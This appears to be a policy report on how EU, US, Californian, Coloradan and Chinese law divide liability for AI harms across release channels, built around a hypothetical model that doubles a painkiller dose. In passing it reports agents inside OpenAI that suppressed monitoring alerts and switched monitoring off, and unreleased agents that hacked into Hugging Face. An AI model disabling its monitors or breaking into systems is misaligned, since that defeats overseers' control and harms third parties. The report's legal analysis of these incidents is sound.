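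Use by a company's own staff should count as a separate stage. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. No customer had used these agents, so a rule that began at release would not have covered them.

A required review ties responsibility to a decision. Requiring someone to sign it also identifies a responsible person in advance, as Thompson recommended. If the record shows that reviewers saw a risk and approved the model anyway, the company can't later claim it didn't know. If they never asked about the risk, the record shows when that omission occurred. If M harms someone, the record might show whether the developer had found the dangerous dose before M reached the pharmacy.

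However, the attack on Hugging Face happened in the first stage, so a review held when a model leaves research would have come too late. The important controls at that stage are the decision to start or continue a run and the power to stop it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These are also the company's own rules, which it can change, and California alleges that it broke earlier ones. Outside scrutiny would make the rules more credible. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They will work there by agreement with OpenAI, unlike a regulator with a right of entry.

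The last stage, external deployment, is the broadest. OpenAI's plan treats it as one step, but a review that approved M for the developer's own app, which has filters and age checks, would reveal little about how M would behave in a toy bear.

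## How does European Union law divide responsibility?

Unlike OpenAI, the European Union can make rules that bind every developer serving its market, and it has done so in two laws. The AI Act requires companies to take steps to prevent harm, and public authorities can fine those that fail. The Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate an injured person. A company can comply with the AI Act and still owe compensation under the directive. Fines go to the public budget, so they don't compensate the customer who took too many painkillers on M's advice.

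The rules under both laws are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 AI Act with effect from 27 July. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own law.

### What the developer of a model must do

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is something people can use, such as a chat app, and a model is the part inside it that produces the answers. M is a "general-purpose AI model" because it can do many tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

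The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company can place a model on the market through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. Under Article 2, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company's location makes no difference. M's developer is therefore M's provider whichever of these channels it uses.

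The Act defines "deployer" narrowly, as an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A pharmacy chain that builds an assistant on M and puts its own name on it is the provider of that assistant. If the chain had bought the finished assistant from a software company, it would be only a deployer.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the model's training data, and keep technical documents ready for the authorities. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The most important duty for dividing responsibility is to inform firms that build on the model. The provider must tell them, without waiting to be asked, about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data, so that they understand what the model can and can't do.

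This narrows the knowledge gap that Cobbe and colleagues describe. But a document about M in general may not mention a wrong dose for one painkiller, and the developer can't disclose an error it never looked for, so the pharmacy still has to test the assistant.

Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add other models. These providers must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

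The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### When a fine-tuned model becomes someone else's

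The European Commission usually doesn't treat a firm like the small one that fine-tuned M on medical text as the provider of a new model, even though the fine-tuning changed M's behaviour. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider if it makes a significant change. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

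Suppose M has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the firm fine-tunes M on 200 million tokens, it uses 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1/25,000 of the threshold. The firm would need 5 trillion tokens of medical text to reach the threshold.

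If M's developer has not disclosed how much computing it used and the firm cannot estimate the amount, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ FLOP. The firm would still fall below that threshold by a factor of about 400. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

The rule spares thousands of small firms from writing documents about a model they didn't train. But computing is a poor measure of danger, since removing a model's refusals, for example, takes very little of it. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, an analysis published by the Future of Life Institute, makes the same criticism and adds that downstream firms may find the amount of computing difficult to measure. Measuring the change in behaviour directly would be better in principle, but Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, in a study for the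 Commission's research centre, found it hard to say how much change makes a new model. They recommended experiments to test whether measures such as computing predict changes in behaviour.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also don't say who must keep the documents accurate after a modification below the threshold. The law firm thinks they imply that the original provider must, even if it had no part in the change. This is at least workable when a customer fine-tunes M on the developer's servers, but it is hard to see how the developer could comply when someone has downloaded the weights and altered them at home.

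The 2026 regulation did not change the one-third test. The AI Office has since published answers to common questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties can shift under these answers with the degree of modification and with who has operational control. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

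### When a customer takes over the provider's duties

The rules for systems are much stricter if the system is "high-risk". That category covers listed uses such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products or is itself such a product. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

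- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants replaces the original company as the provider of that system. The employer then takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

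The 2026 regulation specifies in more detail what the original company must then do for its successor. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company must hand over sufficient technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It now risks a fine if it doesn't. An employer would need this information and access to find out why the chatbot ranked applicants badly.

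But the company can avoid the obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026, a provider that presents a system as broadly useful, without excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as offering a high-risk system (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Developers of general chatbots are therefore likely to exclude such uses in their terms. One clause would keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category and also remove the duty to help a customer who ignores the clause.

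The employer can still get the general documents about the model, and a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will provide. A free and open-source licence exempts suppliers of other tools from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how an employer would get a written agreement from a developer whose weights it had downloaded.

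None of this applies yet, because the regulation postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The pharmacy's assistant is probably an ordinary system if it only repeats the leaflet. It could fall into the second group if it works out a dose for a particular patient, because it may well then be a medical device, and medical devices that need an outside assessment are high-risk.

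### Exemptions for research and open source

The Act does not apply to models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Because the first exemption covers only models used solely for research, it does not cover M if the developer gives a copy to a university but sells access to the same model elsewhere. M is then on the market, and its provider has the usual duties. The university's experimental system may still be exempt.

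The second exemption may be narrower than it looks for the most powerful models. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run, and a developer may have to notify the Commission before that training ends. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so this investigation may show how far the Act applies to testing.

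Open-source release removes some duties but not others:

| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for downstream firms | Exempt | Applies |
| EU representative, if based abroad | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Applies | Applies |
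| Risk assessment and incident reports | Does not arise | Applies |

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it without charge. OpenAI's Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss should meet the licence condition. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement.

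The exemption in the second row is based on the assumption that open weights are transparent enough by themselves, but a pharmacy that downloads M can't identify its weaknesses by reading the weights. It can test M as often as it likes, but so can an API customer. Firms that download the model therefore have no right to the developer's knowledge, even though they need it most because the developer won't be there to filter or monitor anything afterwards.

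The Act mostly exempts open-source systems, as opposed to models, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI output.

### The ban on sexualised images

One of the Act's bans, which has applied since 2 December 2026, takes account of the channel. It prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. EU legislators added it after "nudification" apps spread, and it would cover many of the pictures Grok's users were requesting in January.

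A provider breaks the rule if it builds a system to make such images. It also breaks the rule if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images from its system without significant technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The regulation's preamble suggests measures at nearly every layer, from cleaning the training data and teaching refusals to filtering output and detecting abuse. Someone who only uses the system breaks the rule only if they intend to make the images.

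The measures that count as reasonable depend partly on how the provider released the system. A company that runs a website can track misuse and act on reports, and according to the preamble, companies that keep effective control should do this. When people bypass the safeguards, the provider must respond, but only with measures that are reasonable for its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

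This is a sensible compromise, but it rewards giving up control, because a provider that publishes its system openly has less to do after release than one that keeps it on a server. The rule is fair only if authorities make up for that by demanding more before release, when the developer can still remove the material from the training data. However, the ban covers an AI system whether or not it is part of a social network, which avoids the gap that Ofcom found in British law.

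### Who supervises each version of M

Until this summer, the AI Office dealt mainly with models. Regulation 2026/1744 rewrote Article 75(1) of the Act to make the office the only supervisor of two kinds of system as well. One is a system built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or companies in the same group developed both. The other is a system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

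The Commission therefore supervises the developer's own chat app and Google's AI Overviews. Grok on X would qualify on both grounds. A member state's market authority supervises the pharmacy's assistant, even though the assistant uses the same weights as the developer's app, but the Commission still supervises the model inside it. National authorities that need the technical documents for M can ask the AI Office to request them.

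For systems built on a company's own model, Article 75(1) has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products under EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- some systems provided by police and border authorities and by financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice.

If OpenAI made its own talking bear, a national toy authority would probably supervise it. The exclusive power covers a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same group. National authorities still supervise a hospital's own conduct when it uses the developer's app.

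This arrangement gives the hardest investigations to a single, better-informed authority. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its data, which could preserve the logs used to trace where an answer came from. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until a company complies. If a national authority suspects a company the office supervises, it can ask the office to step in, and the office must answer within four months.

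The weakness is that one fault in M could lead to separate inquiries in several countries, each into a different assistant, and another in Brussels. The Act requires the authorities to cooperate, but makes none of them responsible for noticing that the cases have the same cause. In practice, only the AI Office could notice this, because it supervises M itself.

The procedure for these investigations is not yet final. The Commission published draft rules on 12 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The AI Office normally has five years to fine a company. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company under investigation could see some of the evidence only through outside advisers. Consultation ended on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

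### Who pays the injured person

The AI Act gives the painkiller customer a right to complain to an authority but no right to damages. The customer would seek damages under the Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985 and imposes strict liability for defective products.

The Directive ends an old argument by expressly making software a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. Its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after release.

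It is harder to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect in software or just wrong information, which the Directive doesn't cover. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on.

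M's developer could make the same argument about the painkiller. The customer could reply, more persuasively, that the newspaper only carried a columnist's advice, whereas M's function is to compose answers, so a model that composes dangerous ones is working badly. But the court made that ruling under the old rules, and until it decides a case about AI, a claim over bad advice is less certain than a claim over, for example, an injury from something a robot dropped.

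If the customer gets past that point, several companies may have to pay under the Directive. The pharmacy is liable as the manufacturer of the assistant. M is a component of the assistant, so its developer is also liable if M was defective and made the assistant defective. The developer can avoid liability by showing that the pharmacy's design or instructions caused the defect, for instance because the assistant fetched the leaflet for the wrong tablet. The American component-part doctrine has a similar rule.

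If both are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the developer bears the loss if the pharmacy is bankrupt. No contract can limit what the customer recovers, but the clause that caps the developer's liability at a year's fees still applies between the two companies. The Directive also allows a very small software maker to have a company that buys its software agree in advance not to seek recourse against it.

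A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then offers it to others, becomes a manufacturer as well. It is not liable for a defect in a part that its modification did not affect. That defence suits a company that fits new brakes to a car whose original airbag is faulty, but it is difficult to apply to the firm that fine-tuned M. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, and nobody can identify the part that contains the dose. Comparing the two versions' answers would be a better way to judge whether fine-tuning affected the defect.

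The rules also make it easier to sue over imported products. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. If there is neither, they can sometimes sue the company that stored and shipped the product. A European family whose child was hurt by a bear like Kumma would not have to sue FoloToy in Singapore.

### Getting the evidence

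The Directive helps the customer prove a defect. If the customer's evidence makes the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. That could include the log, the system prompt and the results of safety tests.

In some situations the court must also presume that the product was defective, and the company then has to prove otherwise:

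- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

The court must also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the customer shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The customer would have to show less under Hilbert's proposed presumption.

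The presumption about safety rules connects the two laws, because a company that broke the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would make its victims' claims much easier to prove. But the EU has postponed those rules until late 2027 or August 2028, which also delays one of the simplest ways to prove a defect. Not every breach would help a claim, since a missing watermark, for example, doesn't suggest that the dose was wrong.

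The manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded that defence. It usually can't argue that the software was safe when it first went on sale if a later update within the manufacturer's control made it dangerous, or if the manufacturer failed to supply a needed safety update. This rule affects the app and the API most, because their maker keeps changing them.

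### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the Directive, and only for certain losses: death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. The painkiller customer and the family of a teenager who died would be covered. The Munich publisher would not, because it is a company and a false accusation is not one of these losses. Nor would Hugging Face, or a passenger who lost a few hundred euros because an airline's chatbot misquoted a fare. The Directive also leaves out discrimination and breaches of privacy, so victims of these harms depend on other laws, which often require them to prove fault.

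Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A volunteer who posts a fine-tuned model as a hobby is therefore exempt, but a company that builds that model into a paid product is liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights, because a release can be commercial even if it is free. A developer that publishes M to attract customers to its API would have trouble arguing that the release was non-commercial.

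The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules still govern earlier releases, though a substantial update can make an old product count as new. Dates may also differ between countries. If a state has not passed its law in time, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. A national court can only interpret the existing law to fit the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

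### The dispute over the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. It would not have created strict liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

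On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal, and the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

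Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the 2026 regulation, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. Her side thinks Europe needs less regulation, especially since parts of that Act have not yet taken effect.

Kokalari and the Greens each chose a weak example. The AI Act does not answer a demand for compensation well, because it gives victims none. Kokalari could have made a better argument by citing the Product Liability Directive, which will soon give injured people much of what the Greens are asking for. The Greens' example of an exploding charger is weak because existing law already covers it, and the 2022 proposal would have treated AI companies less strictly than charger manufacturers.

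The case for a new law is strongest for harms the Directive doesn't cover. These include financial loss, damage to reputation, discrimination, and accidents during testing, since a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market. The proposal the Commission withdrew would have helped with some of these by making fault easier to prove. It would have done little for testing accidents unless the model also counted as a high-risk system or the victim could identify a careless act, so van Sparrentak's version would have to go further to cover them.

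### M in each channel

Suppose that M was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. It first reaches the EU market after 9 December 2026 and doubles the painkiller dose in every channel. The table is based on the assumption that courts treat a dangerous answer as a defect.

| Channel | Position under the AI Act | Supervisor | Who may have to pay under the Directive |
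|---|---|---|---|
| Research release to a university | University's system exempt if it serves only research; developer keeps its duties for M if M is on the market | Commission for M | Developer, if the supply was commercial; otherwise national negligence law decides |
| Open weights from the developer | Developer is M's provider, with fewer duties if the licence qualifies | Commission for M | Developer, if the release was commercial |
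| Medical version from the small firm | Firm is far below the model threshold, but is a system's provider if it offers a chat service | Commission for M; national authority for the service | Firm, if its change was substantial and it acts commercially; perhaps the developer too |
| Pharmacy's assistant, through the API | Developer is M's provider; pharmacy is the assistant's provider | Commission for M; national authority for the assistant | Both, and the customer can recover everything from either |
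| Developer's own app | Developer is the provider of both model and app | AI Office for both | Developer |

Responsibility under the two laws often falls on different companies. In the pharmacy's case, the authority that supervises the assistant would look first at the pharmacy, while the customer's lawyer would probably look first at the developer, which has more money. The firm that made the medical version has hardly any duties under the rules for models, but it could owe all of a patient's damages. Someone who runs the open weights at home and takes the double dose may recover damages only if the developer gave M away as part of its business.

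## How do the United States, China and other countries divide it?

The European Union places some duty on nearly every company between the training run and the customer. Other governments regulate fewer of these companies, and they differ on which. California regulates the developers of the largest models, Colorado divides duties between developers and deployers, and China places responsibility first on whoever offers the service to the public. The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so injured Americans still depend mostly on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

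### California's rules for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its duties on the developer that trains the model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer's group also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. M took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about one-sixteenth of the threshold, so SB 53 would not cover it in any channel.

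A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of the risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation, and none of that money goes to victims.

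The law requires the same report from a developer whether it publishes a model's weights, sells access through an API or launches an app. All three count as "deploying" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. But the framework must also cover risks from the company's own internal use, and a large developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks.

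A firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model takes on no duties, because the definition covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The one-third test in EU law has much the same effect for firms that make small modifications.

SB 53 also has a version of the added-risk test. A risk does not count as catastrophic if the model only gives out information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A Californian developer therefore can't point to other companies' models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to show that its own adds little risk.

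The main weakness of California's law is that so much harm has to be at stake. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

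### California's ban on blaming the AI

A second Californian law, AB 316, has no size threshold. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The State Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would therefore fail in California, whether M's developer, the firm that fine-tuned M or the pharmacy chain made it.

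However, all three could still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The pharmacy can't blame M, for example, but it can blame M's developer. AB 316 removes a defense without creating a new duty, so the customer still has to rely on the older rule, described in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, that people must pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

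In California, the division of fault can change how much the customer receives. In a negligence case with several defendants, each is liable for all of the economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only for its own share of other losses, such as pain. Suppose the customer loses $60,000 in bills and earnings, and the court values the pain at $40,000. The developer is 30 per cent at fault and the pharmacy, which is bankrupt, is 70 per cent at fault. The developer owes the full $60,000 plus 30 per cent of the $40,000, or $72,000 in total. The customer does not receive the other $28,000, which they could have recovered from the developer under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

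### Colorado's split between developers and deployers

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law to give developers and deployers separate duties. It was meant to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, tell deployers about the system's training data and limits, and warn them if it turned out to discriminate. Deployers had to assess their own use every year, tell people about the system and let them appeal to a human. A company that substantially modified a system also counted as a developer.

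This division of responsibility roughly follows what each side knows. But a general chatbot could avoid being classified as high-risk if its use policy banned discriminatory or harmful content. EU law similarly lets a provider avoid some duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

The 2024 act never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that begins on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments but still divides duties between developers, who must give deployers technical documents, and deployers, who must tell people about the system, explain unfavourable decisions and offer a human review. The pharmacy's assistant would probably fall outside both versions, since answering a question about tablets does not decide whether anyone gets treatment.

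### Federal bills that would make developers liable

Several members of Congress want a national rule, and most of their bills focus first on the developer. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. It would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue a developer, for example over a defective design or a failure to warn.

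Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by deliberately misusing the system against its intended purpose. The firm that fine-tuned M on medical text would probably meet the first test, but the pharmacy probably would not if it only wrote a system prompt. The bill therefore shifts liability toward developers much more than current law does, and a pharmacy that ignored the developer's warnings might be liable as a developer only if it deliberately misused the system.

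Another bill, the CLAIM Act by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help people who never used the product, such as the target of a false accusation.

The most recent push came after the summer's hacking incidents. At a Senate hearing on "rogue" agents on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that AI agents are products. He wanted to make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties supported civil and criminal liability for makers and users. The next day Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

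The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives its two tests:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

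An operator would be liable only if it knew of the danger, while a developer could be liable for failing to notice it. That is a demanding standard for developers under a law that carries criminal penalties, but it reflects their greater ability to discover the danger, since they can test an agent for hacking ability before anyone else uses it. The leading developers already run such tests, so they would find it hard to deny knowing what their agents can do, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

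The senators want the change because current law may not apply to the developers at all. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, would not bring such a charge under the present statute. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks the first company whose agents broke loose could say it had no idea they might, but that no company can say so after several incidents. Kajunju's argument is persuasive about negligence but less so about this statute, because knowing that some agent may one day break into something is different from knowing about a particular intrusion.

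Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so that cases against them would not depend on what anybody knew.

Most Republicans on the panel were closer to President Trump, who wants to hold back on regulation to compete with China. On 29 September, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". A victim couldn't sue for breach of a moral commitment, but a public promise about safety can be used as evidence in a deception case, as California is doing with OpenAI's earlier assurances.

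Another bill would regulate the developer's control over a model instead of liability for harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their most advanced models, according to Lieu's office. It would generally apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI and to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day. A developer can meet this duty for its app and its API, but it can't suspend weights that people have already downloaded. Unless the final text makes an exception, the bill might in practice stop large developers from publishing the weights of their most advanced models.

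### Altman's liability proposal

OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a liability framework after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports that it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

This idea would base liability on the model's ability, whichever channel it reaches people through. Such a rule could cover a model still being tested, which product liability law does not do well. It would also apply to a small group of companies that can afford to pay. But it would not help the painkiller customer, or the families suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT told their relatives. Altman has accepted the case for liability where his company's lapse was hardest to deny, while OpenAI is still fighting the claims about its main product.

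### Bills that would protect developers

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would reduce frontier developers' liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

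California and Illinois ask developers for similar documents but attach different legal consequences to them. California requires developers to publish them and leaves their other liability unchanged, whereas the Illinois bill would give developers who publish them immunity from claims of ordinary carelessness. That immunity would apply only when the harm is enormous, so a careless developer could owe damages to one poisoned customer but nothing to the victims of a disaster that killed a hundred people. Supporters can reply that no company could insure itself against losses of that size. That supports capping the damages or sharing them with the state, but it is a weak argument for leaving the victims with nothing.

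The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers in a narrower set of cases, when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use AI in their work. The professional would be responsible for mistakes if the developer had published enough about the model and its known failures. This makes some sense when a pharmacist asks M about a dose, because a pharmacist should recognise one that is twice the safe maximum. The bill would not protect the developer when a customer asks, since it would make no sense to hold the customer responsible.

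A federal law that overrides state law could have wider effects than either bill. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Under such a law, a state could not punish M's developer if a fraudster used M to write letters to pensioners. The painkiller case is different, because the customer did nothing unlawful and M gave the wrong dose by itself. But if the pharmacy broke the law by offering medical advice without a pharmacist, M's developer might claim protection by arguing that the injury resulted from the pharmacy's unlawful conduct. It is unclear whether "penalise" would cover compensation as well as fines.

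By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bargain. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks", and the government could block some releases, with a role for the federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). In return, the draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

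That could be a bad trade for most victims. A federal duty limited to catastrophes would not help someone who took too many tablets, and the override might remove AB 316, which does help that person. Negligence law might survive because it is not specific to AI, but that depends on the final wording. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). The White House's March recommendation would still give them a partial shield.

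### China: whoever offers the service to the public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in China, whereas SB 53 applies to model developers. The provider of such a service has the responsibility of a producer of online content, which is heavier than that of a website hosting other people's posts. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model (for example, through further training), and report the matter to the authorities.

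The measures expressly count companies that offer the service through an API as providers. M's developer would therefore be a provider if it sold API access to the public, and the pharmacy chain would be one because its customers use the assistant. The measures do not cover companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. This exemption depends on the actual audience, so labelling a website "for research" would not exempt the developer if the site were open to everyone.

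The measures probably do not cover a developer that publishes only weights, because it offers files and not a service. They would cover a company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot with them. Big Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek also run their own apps and APIs, so they have a provider's duties anyway.

Chinese authorities check models and apps separately. A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the technical standard behind the filing, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of sampled questions, refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless questions. The last limit prevents a developer from passing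 by making the model refuse everything.

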